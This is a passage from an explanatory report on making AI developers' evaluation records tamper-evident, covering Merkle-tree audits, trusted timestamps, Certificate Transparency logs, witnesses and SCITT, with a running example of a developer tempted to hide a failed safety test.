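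Digital signatures rely on public-key cryptography, unlike the hashes in a chain or tree. If a quantum computer let outsiders forge the developer's signature, an auditor could still check every inclusion proof against a tree head. But the developer could deny issuing the tree head for the log that recorded run 614 as a fail, and claim that someone forged the signature. A new log should therefore use post-quantum signatures from the start.

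### Two kinds of audit

Crosby and Wallach call a demand for an inclusion proof a membership audit, and a demand for a consistency proof an incremental audit. Whoever submitted an event should do a membership audit immediately to check that the logger added it, and auditors can do more later. After a successful incremental audit, the auditor can discard the older commitment, so it has to store only one, however long the log becomes.

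Membership audits alone would miss a rewritten history. If the developer rebuilds the log after run 700 to show run 614 as a pass, the new log passes every membership audit because it contains the false pass. Only an incremental audit against an older commitment would expose the change. The auditor must also get commitments from more than one source, in case the developer shows different logs to different parties.

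Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could check a random selection of commitments rather than every one, since a logger that tampers regularly would have almost no chance of escaping detection. But the developer with a bad result in run 614 needs to tamper only once. Suppose auditors check a random tenth of all commitments. If the developer rewrites run 614 before adding another run, only one commitment contradicts the new version, and the developer has a 90% chance of going undetected. If the developer waits until after run 700, 87 commitments contradict the new version, and the chance falls to about one in 10,000.

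Random checks are weakest against quick tampering, which is the kind most likely to succeed. They also save very little work at 1,000 evaluations a week, so auditors may as well check every commitment.

### Deleting a record without hiding anything

A developer may have good reasons to delete old records, such as a data-destruction policy that requires it. In a Merkle tree, the developer can delete a record and keep only its hash, and the proofs for all other records will still work. The auditor then has to decide whether the developer deleted the record because it had expired or to hide something embarrassing.

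Crosby and Wallach solve this with labels. Suppose run 614 gets the label "keep" when it enters the log, and the other six runs in the tree above do not. A hash in the tree also gets the label if either of the two hashes below it has it, so d, h, k and the top are all labeled "keep". The labels go into the hashes, so nobody can change them later without changing the tree head.

The developer may now delete runs 615 and 616, as long as it retains their combined hash, i. If an auditor asks for run 615, the developer answers with i and a proof that i belongs in the tree and has no "keep" label. It can't give such a proof for run 614, because every hash above that run has the label.

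In a test on the four million original messages, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the messages from one server. About 2% of the events remained, and the reduced tree took up 2.3% of the original space. The logger can no longer produce proofs for commitments from the deleted stretches, so auditors have to finish any audits that use those commitments before the deletion.

Labels also help with searches. If the developer labels failed runs, an auditor can ask for all of them and get a proof that the log contains no others with that label. A developer that labeled run 614 as failed could not leave it off the list.

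Both uses depend on honest labels, and an AI developer would be labeling its own runs. If the labels were expiry dates, the developer could give run 614 a period of one day, delete it on the second day and give the auditor a valid proof that the log's rules allowed this. The auditor could insist on a minimum period for all evaluations and have each hash in the tree carry the earliest expiry date below it. The label at the top would then show whether any run had too short a period, and the auditor could ask for that run before it expired.

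## How can a third party prove when a record existed?

Hash chains and Merkle trees fix the order of a log's entries but not their dates. If a developer runs its safety tests a month after the release and backdates all the records, the log it builds from them will pass every inclusion and consistency check. An auditor who held a hash from before the release could expose the fraud, but one hired later wouldn't have it. A trusted timestamp, which is a third party's signed statement that a given hash existed at a given time, can help.

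### Why a signed date is not enough

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, leaves no page blank, and has a notary stamp the book regularly, so anyone who forges an old entry will probably leave physical traces. Editing a digital file leaves no physical traces, and the file's owner can also change the date in it. If the head of evaluations signs a report dated June 3, her signature shows that she approved that text, including the date, but she could have signed it in July.

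An outside timestamping service can date a document from its hash alone. The client sends the hash, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back, so it doesn't have to store anything. Haber and Stornetta propose this to fix three problems with a simpler scheme, in which the client sends the whole document and the service notes the date and keeps a copy: the service can read the document, long documents are slow to send and take a lot of space to store, and the service may lose or damage its copy.

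But the service can still sign a statement with any date. A developer that bribes or owns the service can get a valid signature today on a statement dated last month.

### Linking each timestamp to the next

Haber and Stornetta's solution is to include information from the previous request in each certificate. The certificate for request n is

C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n))

Here t(n) is the time, id(n) is the client's identification number, and y(n) is the hash the client sent. L(n) links the certificate to the one before:

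L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

This is a hash chain, and the service's clients hold its pieces. The service also tells each client who made the next request, once that request arrives.

Suppose that on June 3 a hospital makes request 5,001 and a law firm makes request 5,002. A month later, a developer persuades the service to issue it a false certificate with the number 5,001 and the June date. If that certificate were genuine, the law firm's certificate would contain the hash of the developer's report. But the law firm has had its certificate since June, and it contains the hospital's hash. An auditor who doubts the developer's certificate can ask the law firm for its copy, then ask the next client, and so on. The service also can't issue a certificate for a future date, because it would need hashes from requests it hasn't received yet.

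The service could still invent a long series of clients and hope the auditor gives up before reaching a real one. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* also demonstrates a collusion attack on the scheme. The scheme also depends on clients keeping their certificates. Haber and Stornetta reduce this problem by linking each request to several later ones, so an auditor can ask any of those clients.

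They also propose a scheme that needs no central service. A repeatable but random-looking calculation on the document's hash selects other clients, who must each sign the hash with the current time. To get a false timestamp, someone would need a document whose hash selects only clients willing to lie. If half of all clients would lie and each timestamp needs 100 signatures, finding such a hash takes about 2^100 attempts. The drawback is that all 100 selected clients must respond promptly.

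*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes how to combine time-stamping requests in trees, so that one published hash can cover many documents. According to Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, the security of such a scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available.

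### The RFC 3161 exchange

The standard internet protocol for timestamps, RFC 3161, does without linking and trusts the service, which it calls a time-stamping authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the exchange. For run 614 it would go as follows:

1. The developer hashes the file.
2. It sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function, usually with a nonce, which is a large random number that the developer uses only once.
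3. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the file.
4. The authority returns a signed token that contains the hash, the time, a unique serial number, the nonce and a reference to the authority's policy.
5. The developer checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, makes sure that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate, and stores the token with the file.

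The nonce stops anyone from passing off an old response as a new one. Years later, an auditor can hash the file, compare the result with the hash in the token, and check the authority's signature and certificate.

A token can also include a margin of error for its time. If the time is 10:00:00 and the margin is one second, the authority created the token between 9:59:59 and 10:00:01. A reader can tell which of two such tokens came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart or the authority guarantees that it issues tokens in order.

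The standard lets an organization run an authority for its own internal use. That might satisfy a developer's board, but an outsider would again have to trust the developer about the date.

### Four places to anchor a hash

A developer can have a commercial authority sign a hash, use an authority with special legal status in the EU, print the hash in a newspaper, or put it in a public blockchain.

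| Anchor | Who or what must be trusted | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial authority | The authority, its clock and its control of its key | A second or finer, with any margin stated in the token | The provider's fee |
| EU qualified timestamp | The same, with official supervision of the provider | As for a commercial authority | The provider's fee |
| Newspaper | The survival of genuine copies in libraries and archives | The day of printing | The price of a small notice |
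| Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day | Free |

Fees for any of these can be low, because one timestamp can cover many files. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company add the hash of each document to a daily log and timestamp only the log. An auditor could then detect whether any logged document had been changed or had gone missing.

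A qualified timestamp carries the most legal weight in the EU. Under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, courts presume that the timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data is intact. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that this presumption holds throughout the EU. Anyone who disputes the date would therefore need evidence against it. Courts may also admit other electronic timestamps, but without the presumption. For run 614, the presumption would cover the file's date and integrity, but not whether a "pass" recorded in it was correct.

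*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists standards that a timestamp provider can meet to be presumed compliant with the law. The provider must keep its signing key in certified hardware, use approved algorithms, scan its network for vulnerabilities every quarter and run a penetration test every year. It must also support RFC 3161, so a developer could switch from an ordinary timestamping authority with little change to its own software.

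Publishing a hash in a newspaper is slow, but forging an old edition would mean replacing every surviving copy. In a mailing list post, May (1994) quoted a message from a planned timestamping service, which said it would complete a tree more than once a minute and make the top hashes widely available. If such a service printed a hash only once a week, the newspaper would confirm only that the records beneath that hash existed by the day of printing, and readers would still have to trust the service for the exact minute.

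OpenTimestamps uses Bitcoin in much the same way. Bitcoin groups its transactions into blocks, and each block has a short header that contains an approximate time and the top hash of a Merkle tree of the transactions. Todd, a Bitcoin developer, designed OpenTimestamps to combine any number of files into a tree and put the tree's top hash in one transaction. The proof for a file is a list of steps, such as "add these bytes" and "hash the result", that leads from the file to the block header. According to slides from the software conference SFSCON (2025), dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps.

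Bitcoin takes a few hours to confirm a timestamp, so public servers called calendars issue a provisional one in about a second. The provisional timestamp depends on a calendar staying online until the developer downloads the full proof. A dishonest calendar can't forge a finished proof, because anyone can check it against the blockchain.

A timestamp that is uncertain by a few hours can settle which month a test took place, but not whether a developer finished a report at eleven, before releasing the model at noon. A developer could get the precise time from a timestamping authority and use OpenTimestamps as a check on the authority. The second timestamp costs almost nothing, and anyone trying to backdate a record by a month would have to defeat both.

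### Keeping a timestamp valid for ten years

A lawsuit over run 614 might come ten years after the run, when the time-stamping authority may no longer exist. Under RFC 3161, if an authority revokes the certificate for its signing key and gives an innocent reason, such as going out of business, the tokens it signed before then remain valid. If it gives no reason, readers must reject all the tokens signed with that key.

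A stolen key does more damage because the thief can sign tokens with any date, so genuine old tokens lose their value as evidence too. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which could help separate genuine tokens from backdated ones. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, since a thief would then need both keys.

Cryptographic algorithms also become easier to break over time. Haber and Stornetta point out that if someone breaks a hash function, every timestamp that relies on it comes into question, whereas electronic payments made before their cryptography is broken remain valid. A forger would still need two meaningful documents with the same hash, which are hard to find because very few strings of characters are acceptable English. AI evaluation records have less of this protection because a developer adds random data to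 short records to hide their content, and a forger can vary that data to change the hash. The record format should therefore fix the length of the random part.

A developer can keep a timestamp useful as evidence by renewing it before its cryptography fails. Suppose a developer gets a token for run 614 in 2026. In 2029, a new authority timestamps that token using a stronger signature scheme, and in 2031 someone breaks the old scheme. A court in 2036 can use the newer token to establish that the 2026 token existed by 2029, before anyone could have forged it. If the developer had waited until 2032 to renew, the court could not rule out a forgery.

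Gondrom et al. (2007), in *RFC 4998*, provide a standard format for this kind of evidence, whether the timestamp covers a single file or a whole tree. Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the standard, describe a simple and a more complex kind of renewal:

- In timestamp renewal, the archive hashes the old timestamp and has an authority timestamp the result. This is enough if the signature scheme is weakening or a certificate is about to expire.
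- In hash-tree renewal, the archive also hashes the original files again with a new function. It has to do this if the old hash function is weakening.

The Bouncy Castle cryptography library, for example, already supports both kinds of renewal. But an auditor who holds only the hash and token for run 614 can't do a hash-tree renewal, because it requires the file itself. A developer that prefers to let the evidence expire could just not renew it. The audit contract should therefore require either that the developer renew the evidence or that an independent archive keep an encrypted copy of the file that it can hash again.

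AI has made renewals harder to schedule. The December 5 joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI describes weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but it doesn't name an algorithm or mention hash functions or digital signatures. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. NIST (2026) urges organizations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk systems.

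The joint statement does not show whether a particular timestamp is at risk. Renewing important tokens early with a post-quantum signature would be an easy precaution, but not every scheme designed to resist quantum computers is safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens one such signature scheme, HAWK, though it affects no systems in use. Linked timestamps and OpenTimestamps proofs are useful backups because their evidence of time depends on hashes, so a broken signature scheme would not by itself let anyone backdate a record.

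### What "no later than" leaves open

A valid timestamp proves that the data existed no later than time T, allowing for the clock's margin of error. This prevents simple backdating, because a developer that first writes its test report a month after the release can't get an honest timestamping service to issue a token dated before the release.

The timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain date, but not when the evaluation ran. If a file has a token from June 3, the developer could have run the evaluation that morning or in February, perhaps on an earlier checkpoint. Bayer and colleagues explain that to show something happened after a certain moment, a document has to include events that nobody could have predicted. For example, an auditor could send the developer a random number on Monday that determines which test questions the model gets. If the developer timestamps a genuine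 transcript of those answers on Friday, the run must have taken place between Monday and Friday. Putting the number at the top of the file would not be enough, because the developer could add it to a transcript from February.

A timestamp also can't show what happened to the file before the authority received its hash. Haber and Stornetta argue that routine timestamping works well for companies with many documents, because by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. That would protect a transcript whose importance emerges only after an accident. But anyone who reads the transcript of run 614 can see at once that the model has written attack code. The test software should therefore request the timestamp automatically when the run ends, before any employee can read the transcript.

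### Ten sealed reports

A developer can also prepare several versions of a record and timestamp them all. Suppose that before a release it writes ten risk reports with different conclusions, such as that the model can't help with cyberattacks, that it can but the filters will prevent this, or that the danger is serious and the release should be delayed. The developer adds a random number to each report and timestamps all ten hashes. A year later, somebody uses the model in an attack, and a court asks what the developer knew. The developer produces whichever report helps its case and deletes the other nine.

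A report can pass every check even if its producer also timestamped a conflicting version. Its hash matches the token, the authority is honest and the date is correct. Todd makes the same point about a colleague who denies what he said in a chat. Anyone who knew in advance that the conversation would matter could have timestamped two conflicting versions of it.

The court is unlikely to notice. The ten hashes look unrelated, and RFC 3161 forbids the authority to name the requester in the token. An authority might know which customer paid for the tokens, but the developer could spread its requests over several authorities or use OpenTimestamps for free. It could also put all ten reports in one Merkle tree, buy a single timestamp, and later show the inclusion proof for one report. Honest developers also use trees, so the tree would not look suspicious.

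The trick works only if the developer can guess which versions it might need. A developer could write ten short reports in an afternoon, but preparing ten sets of 1,000 transcripts would take much more work, and the false sets might not match the model's responses when an auditor repeats some of the prompts. Timestamps on detailed evidence are therefore harder to abuse than timestamps on a one-page conclusion.

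### Numbering the commitments

To prevent the trick, the developer has to make all its commitments under one identity and in one public list. Haber and Stornetta's certificates already include the client's identity and a sequence number, although the numbers run across all the service's clients. An AI developer would need its own numbering and a few rules:

1. Every entry gets the next number and a label, such as "entry 41, final cyber risk report, model A".
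2. Each entry covers one document. If it covers a tree, the developer must be ready to open the whole tree.
3. The developer has to account for every number, and may not rely on a timestamped report that isn't in the list.

Now the ten reports take up entries 41 to 50, all with the same label. When the developer opens entry 43, the court can ask for the other nine. If the developer had labelled all ten as something else, such as financial reports, the label on entry 43 would not match the report it opened. The developer may have an innocent reason for making several entries, such as correcting a mistake that a reviewer found, and it can show this by opening them all. If it says it has lost the report for entry 44, nobody can recover the report from the hash, but the court will know that the report existed and can draw its own conclusions.

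A developer could try to evade the rules by using a subsidiary's name or an employee's private account. It should announce its list before the first evaluation so it can't present a more convenient one later.

Everyone must also see the same list. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the same trick by showing the court one report as entry 41 and the auditor another, even if both lists are numbered perfectly.

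## How do transparency logs catch a record keeper who shows different histories?

A developer could put its numbered commitments in a transparency log, an append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can check. If everyone sees the same version of the log, the developer can't give the court and the auditor different reports as entry 41. Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this kind, covers website certificates, and its operators have had more than a decade to learn how such logs fail.

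### Why the web needed public logs

Companies called certificate authorities issue website certificates. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and obtained a valid certificate for google.com. Dowling, Günther and colleagues date the certificate to July in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*. The intruder may have used it for weeks before August 28, when large-scale attacks on users in Iran came to light. Browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar's signature on it was genuine, and Google had no public list to check for certificates in its own name.

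Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the DigiNotar break-in led Google to propose Certificate Transparency. The system helps a site's owner find a bad certificate, though it doesn't stop a certificate authority from issuing one. In September 2015, for example, Google employees discovered certificates that nobody at Google had requested for two Google subdomains. The authority Thawte had issued them three days earlier.

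### From submission to tree head

RFC 9162, by Laurie and colleagues, describes how a certificate gets into a log and who checks it:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends the log a signed preview of it. If the preview is improper, the authority is as much to blame as if it had issued the certificate.
2. The log's operator checks that the submission traces back to an authority the log accepts. This keeps out spam and identifies who is responsible for each entry.
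3. The operator returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
4. The operator adds the entry to the Merkle tree and signs a new tree head, which includes the log's size and the time.
5. The website sends the promise to each browser that connects, along with the certificate.
6. Monitors download every new entry, check the entries against the tree head and look for suspicious certificates. Auditors use inclusion proofs to check that the operator kept its promises, and consistency proofs to check that it hasn't changed old entries.

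The promise lets a website use its certificate immediately, but it also lets an attacker use a bad certificate before it appears in the log. The operator may take the full merge delay to add an entry, and the tree head it shows may be that old as well. An attacker could therefore use a bad certificate for up to twice the merge delay, or two days if the delay is 24 hours, before anyone could find it in the log.

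It can also be hard to tell whether an operator broke a promise. In May 2026, *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) reported log entries whose timestamps implied that the operator had missed its deadline. The operator replied that it had never sent anyone a promise for those entries, and Chrome's rule applies only if the operator sent one. No one can settle this from the log alone, because it doesn't show which promises the operator sent. An AI developer could avoid this problem by adding each run to the tree before confirming it, which is feasible because 1,000 evaluations a week is a tiny load.

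Dowling and colleagues proved that an operator can't forge inclusion or consistency proofs if the hash function is sound. They also proved that a monitor can't frame an honest operator for omitting a promised entry if signatures are also unforgeable. The second result would protect an AI developer from a false accusation.

### Two histories of run 614

The operator can still keep two separate trees and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view would defeat the checks in RFC 9162, and conclude that users must "treat each log as a trusted third party". That is a serious weakness if an AI developer with something to hide runs the log.

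Suppose the developer's log has one entry for each run. The developer shows the auditor the true log of 1,000 runs, but removes run 614 and renumbers the later runs in the version it shows the board. The hashes in the table are invented.

| | Auditor's log | Board's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 613 | run 613: pass | run 613: pass |
| Entry 614 | run 614: fail | the next run, renumbered 614: pass |
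| Size | 1,000 | 999 |
| Tree head | 5d1e | c870 |

Each log passes every check when examined alone. The board can get a valid inclusion proof for any of its 999 entries, and the auditor can get one for any of its 1,000. Detecting the fraud requires comparing the two logs.

The board sends its tree head, which covers 999 entries, to the auditor, whose own head covers 1,000. The board's head might just be one run older, so the auditor asks the developer for a consistency proof between the two heads. The developer can't provide one, because the two logs differ from entry 614 onward.

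If the developer stalls, the auditor can compute the tree head of the first 999 entries in its own log. The result might be 2b94 instead of c870. The developer signed both c870 and 5d1e, so the auditor can give a court the two signed heads and the list of entry hashes as proof of the fraud.

The proof is even simpler if the developer replaced run 614 with a harmless run, so that both logs contain 1,000 entries. The developer has then signed two different heads for logs of the same size, which an honest record keeper never does. Monitors of website certificates look for such pairs of heads, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021), by the developer of the monitor Cert Spotter.

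After splitting the log, the developer can never merge the two versions. It has to maintain both and make sure that nobody who has seen one version ever receives a tree head from the other.

But the comparison works only with recent heads. The two logs have the same first 613 entries, so a head from before run 614 is consistent with both. A developer could keep showing the board that old head and claim testing had paused. To limit this, Laurie and colleagues require operators to provide a head no older than the merge delay. If nothing new has arrived, the operator must sign the same hash again with a new timestamp.

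### Comparing notes

People who use a log can look for a split view by exchanging its tree heads, which researchers call gossip. RFC 9162 leaves gossip undefined, as a subject of ongoing research. Dowling and colleagues list three ways to do it. Browsers can send the promises they have received back through websites, browsers and auditors can use websites as shared pools of tree heads, or browsers can report directly to an auditor they trust.

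Privacy concerns make gossip difficult on the web, because sharing a promise reveals which site somebody visited. An operator could also track users by giving each browser a slightly different tree head, so RFC 9162 requires operators to limit how often they issue new heads.

*Merkle2*, a design for a faster transparency log by Hu, Hooshmand and colleagues, leaves the gossip to auditors. If two auditors hold different signed heads for the same period, they can prove that the server cheated. The security proof assumes that every user can reach at least one honest auditor who is in contact with the others. An attacker who controls a user's connections could break that assumption.

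Gossip would be much easier for AI records because they have few readers. For example, the board's secretary could email a tree head to the auditor every Friday. The likely obstacle is the confidentiality contract that most outside evaluators sign. That contract should explicitly allow evaluators to share and publish tree heads, which reveal how many entries the log has but nothing about their content.

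### How many witnesses would have to lie?

Gossip depends on readers remembering to compare tree heads. A witness is an independent party that checks the log's consistency for them. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes how a witness receives a new tree head, checks a consistency proof from the last head it signed, and countersigns the new one only if the proof is valid. The witness doesn't read the entries, so it could check an AI developer's log without learning anything about run 614, but it also can't tell whether a "pass" is true.

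One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but readers usually require several signatures. Sigsum, a transparency log for signatures, lets each reader's software set its own policy. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains that the policy lists the logs and witnesses the reader accepts and sets a quorum, the number of witnesses that must sign.

Suppose there are M witnesses and the quorum is N. To pass off two versions of its log, the developer needs N signatures on each, or 2N in total. Since there are only M witnesses, at least 2N − M of them must sign both versions. An honest witness would never do that, so at least that many witnesses must be dishonest or hacked. With 15 witnesses, the numbers are:

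| Quorum | Witnesses who must sign both versions | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

A quorum of seven gives no protection, because the developer can show the true log to seven honest witnesses and the false one to seven others. A quorum of fifteen is very hard to defeat, but a single broken machine would stop readers from accepting any new tree head. Ten or twelve seems a sensible compromise. The calculation also depends on the board and the auditor using the same list of witnesses. If their lists have no witness in common, the developer can show a different version to each group, even if every witness is honest.

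Witnesses may also be less independent than their number suggests. The ArmoredWitness project has placed 15 small devices with trusted custodians around the world, but one Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network. A flaw in the shared hardware or software could affect every device. The project wants more organizations to run witnesses. Outsiders checking Google's own evaluation log would want witnesses run by other organizations.

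### Witnesses and tiles in 2025 and 2026

Witnessing software works, but few operators promise a reliable service. TrustFabric's page on transparency.dev lists one witness for development, one for staging (the last step before full service), and a production witness in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that this small operator had a testing witness and a staging witness in late 2026, but no launch date for its production witness. Capacity doesn't seem to be the problem, since IPng has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. An AI developer could start experimenting with witnesses now, but it is too early for a release to depend on one.

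The design of the logs has changed faster. In the older design, the log's server computes a proof each time someone requests one. In the newer design, the operator publishes the tree as fixed files called tiles, and readers download the ones they need and compute the proofs themselves. Filippo Valsorda proposed this approach for certificate logs in 2023. Let's Encrypt (2025), a nonprofit certificate authority, reports that tile-based logs are much cheaper to run and more often available. They also remove the merge delay. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, its current production logs, Sycamore and Willow, both use tiles. Chrome and Safari added IPng's tile-based logs to their trusted lists in October 2025.

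Tiles would suit AI records well. A developer could put the files on ordinary web storage, and an auditor could keep a full copy without requiring any computation from the developer's server. If the auditor downloaded all the tiles, the developer also wouldn't learn which run the auditor was checking.

### Browsers make authorities use the logs

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Hu and colleagues report that Chrome requires logging for certificates issued after April 30, 2018, and that the logs had recorded more than 12 billion certificates by March 2021. An authority that refused to log its certificates would soon lose its customers, because Chrome would show a warning to anyone visiting those customers' websites.

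Browsers also require promises from more than one log. According to Wilson (2025), *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, Mozilla requires promises from two different log operators for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three promises for one valid for longer. An authority that wants to hide a bad certificate from its rightful owner therefore has to get more than one log to cooperate.

These rules left a gap for software that doesn't check the logs, because authorities could let customers opt out of logging certificates that browsers didn't need to accept. DigiCert, a large authority, ended this option on June 1, 2026, because Chrome now requires authorities to log every certificate, even if no browser will ever receive it.

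### Who would play the browser for AI records?

An AI developer currently loses nothing by keeping its evaluations out of a public log. To change that, somebody would have to refuse records that lack an inclusion proof, as browsers refuse certificates that lack a log operator's promise to include them. The external auditors that the leading US developers have agreed to hire could do this, as could insurers, large customers and cloud platforms that resell models. Regulators would have the most power to require these proofs.

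None of them is in as strong a position as Chrome. A browser checks every certificate automatically, and certificate authorities don't pay its maker for approval. But a developer chooses and pays its auditor, and may be able to find a less demanding one. Auditors could resist this pressure more easily if several firms adopted the same rule.

Rejecting anything unlogged also works better against forged certificates than against hidden test results. An attacker can't use a forged certificate without showing it to a browser, which can demand proof that it was logged. The developer doesn't have to show anyone run 614. If an auditor rejects all unlogged results, the developer has a strong reason to log the 999 runs it wants to rely on, but no reason to log the one it wants to hide.

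### How certificate logs have failed

Certificate logs have lost data through ordinary technical faults. On June 30, 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert because the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 didn't produce the tree head that the operator had signed. A single bit had flipped in entry 65,562,066 before the signing, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't change the entry to match the wrong hash or replace a tree head it had already published, so the log became read-only and a new one had to take its place.

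Seven other certificate logs had already failed without affecting web users, according to agwa.name. Browsers handle such failures by continuing to count old promises from a retired log, as long as the certificate also has one from a log in good standing.

An operator can sometimes repair a damaged log using someone else's copy. *Oak 2022* (2022), an incident report on one of Let's Encrypt's logs, describes 370 corrupted entries. Engineers recovered the correct data from a copy that Google kept.

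Growth caused trouble for two DigiCert logs in 2025. Blevins (2025) reported in *DigiCert working to address log issues* that an overloaded database had begun producing errors in the Nessie 2025 log on March 27 and that entries appeared to be missing. DigiCert recommended retiring the log. Its Yeti 2025 log held 1.25 billion entries at the time, but the company had tested the software only up to a billion, and Blevins warned that Yeti might fail too. In July, Chrome retired Yeti 2025 because of "unrecoverable errors", as Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

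Monitors had already fallen behind on Yeti 2025. In April, Westerbaan (2025) wrote in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* that his team could download about 70 entries a second but needed about 120 to keep up, and that its backlog had reached 100 million entries. A slow server can leave even a public log largely unread, so an AI audit contract should set a minimum download speed.

The newer tile-based logs have also had faults. A software bug put incorrect data into two entries of IPng's log halloumi2026h2. In *Retire halloumi2026h2*, van Pelt (2025) recorded the log's retirement on September 8, 2025, less than a month after IPng launched its tile-based logs. Another bug caused Cloudflare's Raio logs to omit some of the supporting certificates that identify who issued an entry. In *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, Valenta (2025) explained that Cloudflare could repair the files because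 the tree's hashes don't cover that part of an entry.

That was convenient for Cloudflare, but a dishonest operator could use the same freedom to rewrite whatever the hashes don't cover. An AI developer's log should therefore hash the whole record, including the checkpoint's name and the test settings. If the hash covered only the transcript, the developer could later attach run 614 to a different model.

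A developer could also fake a breakdown to abandon a log that contains run 614, then start a new one without it. RFC 9162's procedure for closing a log would make this harder. The operator announces the closure, stops taking entries, publishes a final tree head and keeps the old log online for as long as people may need it. A developer should do the same, and make the old log's final tree head the first entry in the new one.

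### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without the permission of Cloudflare, the internet company that uses this address. Millions of devices send requests to this address to find the numerical addresses of websites. Someone who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, could have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and entered the address by mistake.

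All 12 certificates were in public logs. Fina revoked the first after 33 minutes, but one from May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months. On September 1, 2025, somebody posted about the problem on the discussion site Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff misclassified two reports to its vulnerability program and didn't start investigating until September 3, after a third report reached a public mailing list. Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next day.

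Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs and sells a monitoring service, admitted that its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also admitted that it had too little filtering to handle the number of alerts, so it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Most programs that look up website addresses don't require proof of logging, so the certificates would still have worked in those programs if Fina had left them out of the logs.

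Despite its expertise, Cloudflare missed 12 certificates for one of its best-known addresses, so an AI developer's log will also need someone whose job is to read it. Otherwise, a failed run could go unnoticed among thousands of passes. Cloudflare could recognize the wrong certificates because it knew which ones it had ordered, but an outside reader of an AI developer's log has no list of the runs that should be there.

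### Logs for software and signed statements

Other projects have adapted transparency logs to different records:

| Log | What it records | What readers can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | A certificate the site's owner did not request |
| Go checksum database | Hashes of published packages for the Go programming language | Different code under the same version number |
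| Rekor | Signatures on software and related statements | A signature in someone's name that they did not make |
| SCITT | Signed statements about any product | Conflicting statements by one issuer about one product |

Go's standard tools enforce the Go checksum database much as browsers enforce certificate logs. By default, they check a package's hash against the log and refuse the download if it doesn't match. An attacker who wants to give one victim altered code would have to get the log to show that victim a different hash. The same design could reveal whether a developer of downloadable AI models gave different customers different files under one name.

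Sigstore, a project that helps programmers sign software, keeps a log called Rekor. Some developers also use Sigstore to sign AI models. People can search Rekor for signatures in their own name, much as a website's owner searches for certificates. An AI developer could use such a search to find a safety report that an outsider forged in its name, but the search would not show whether a report the developer signed itself was false. Witnesses in the TrustFabric team's earlier network checked both Sigstore's log and the Go database.

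SCITT, a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, is closest to what an AI developer would need. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) describes it. A company signs a statement, such as a test report, and names the product it concerns. A log service checks the signature, registers the statement and returns a receipt that contains an inclusion proof. If the report is sensitive, the company can register only its hash.

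Anyone with access to the log can list all the statements a company has registered. If a company registered ten conflicting risk reports about a model, a court could find them all, as long as the company used the same name for the model in each. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that a company correct a report by registering a new statement under the same name, which leaves the old one in the log.

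The SCITT specifications require that everyone with access see the same statements in the same order, but they let each service choose a log design that ensures this. A developer that ran its own SCITT service would still need witnesses or readers who compare tree heads.

The service must also register its own rules for accepting statements in the log, and apply the latest version of them. If a developer stopped requiring a second signature on safety reports the week before a release, the log would show the change.

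## How would a developer log training and evaluation records this way?

A developer could use one transparency log for a model's whole development, from the list of training data to the signature that approves the release. Witnesses would countersign its tree heads, a timestamping authority would date them, and locked storage would hold the files. Most of these parts already exist and cost little to run. It is harder to decide when to make each commitment, who should hold which key, and what to do when the law requires the developer to delete a record.

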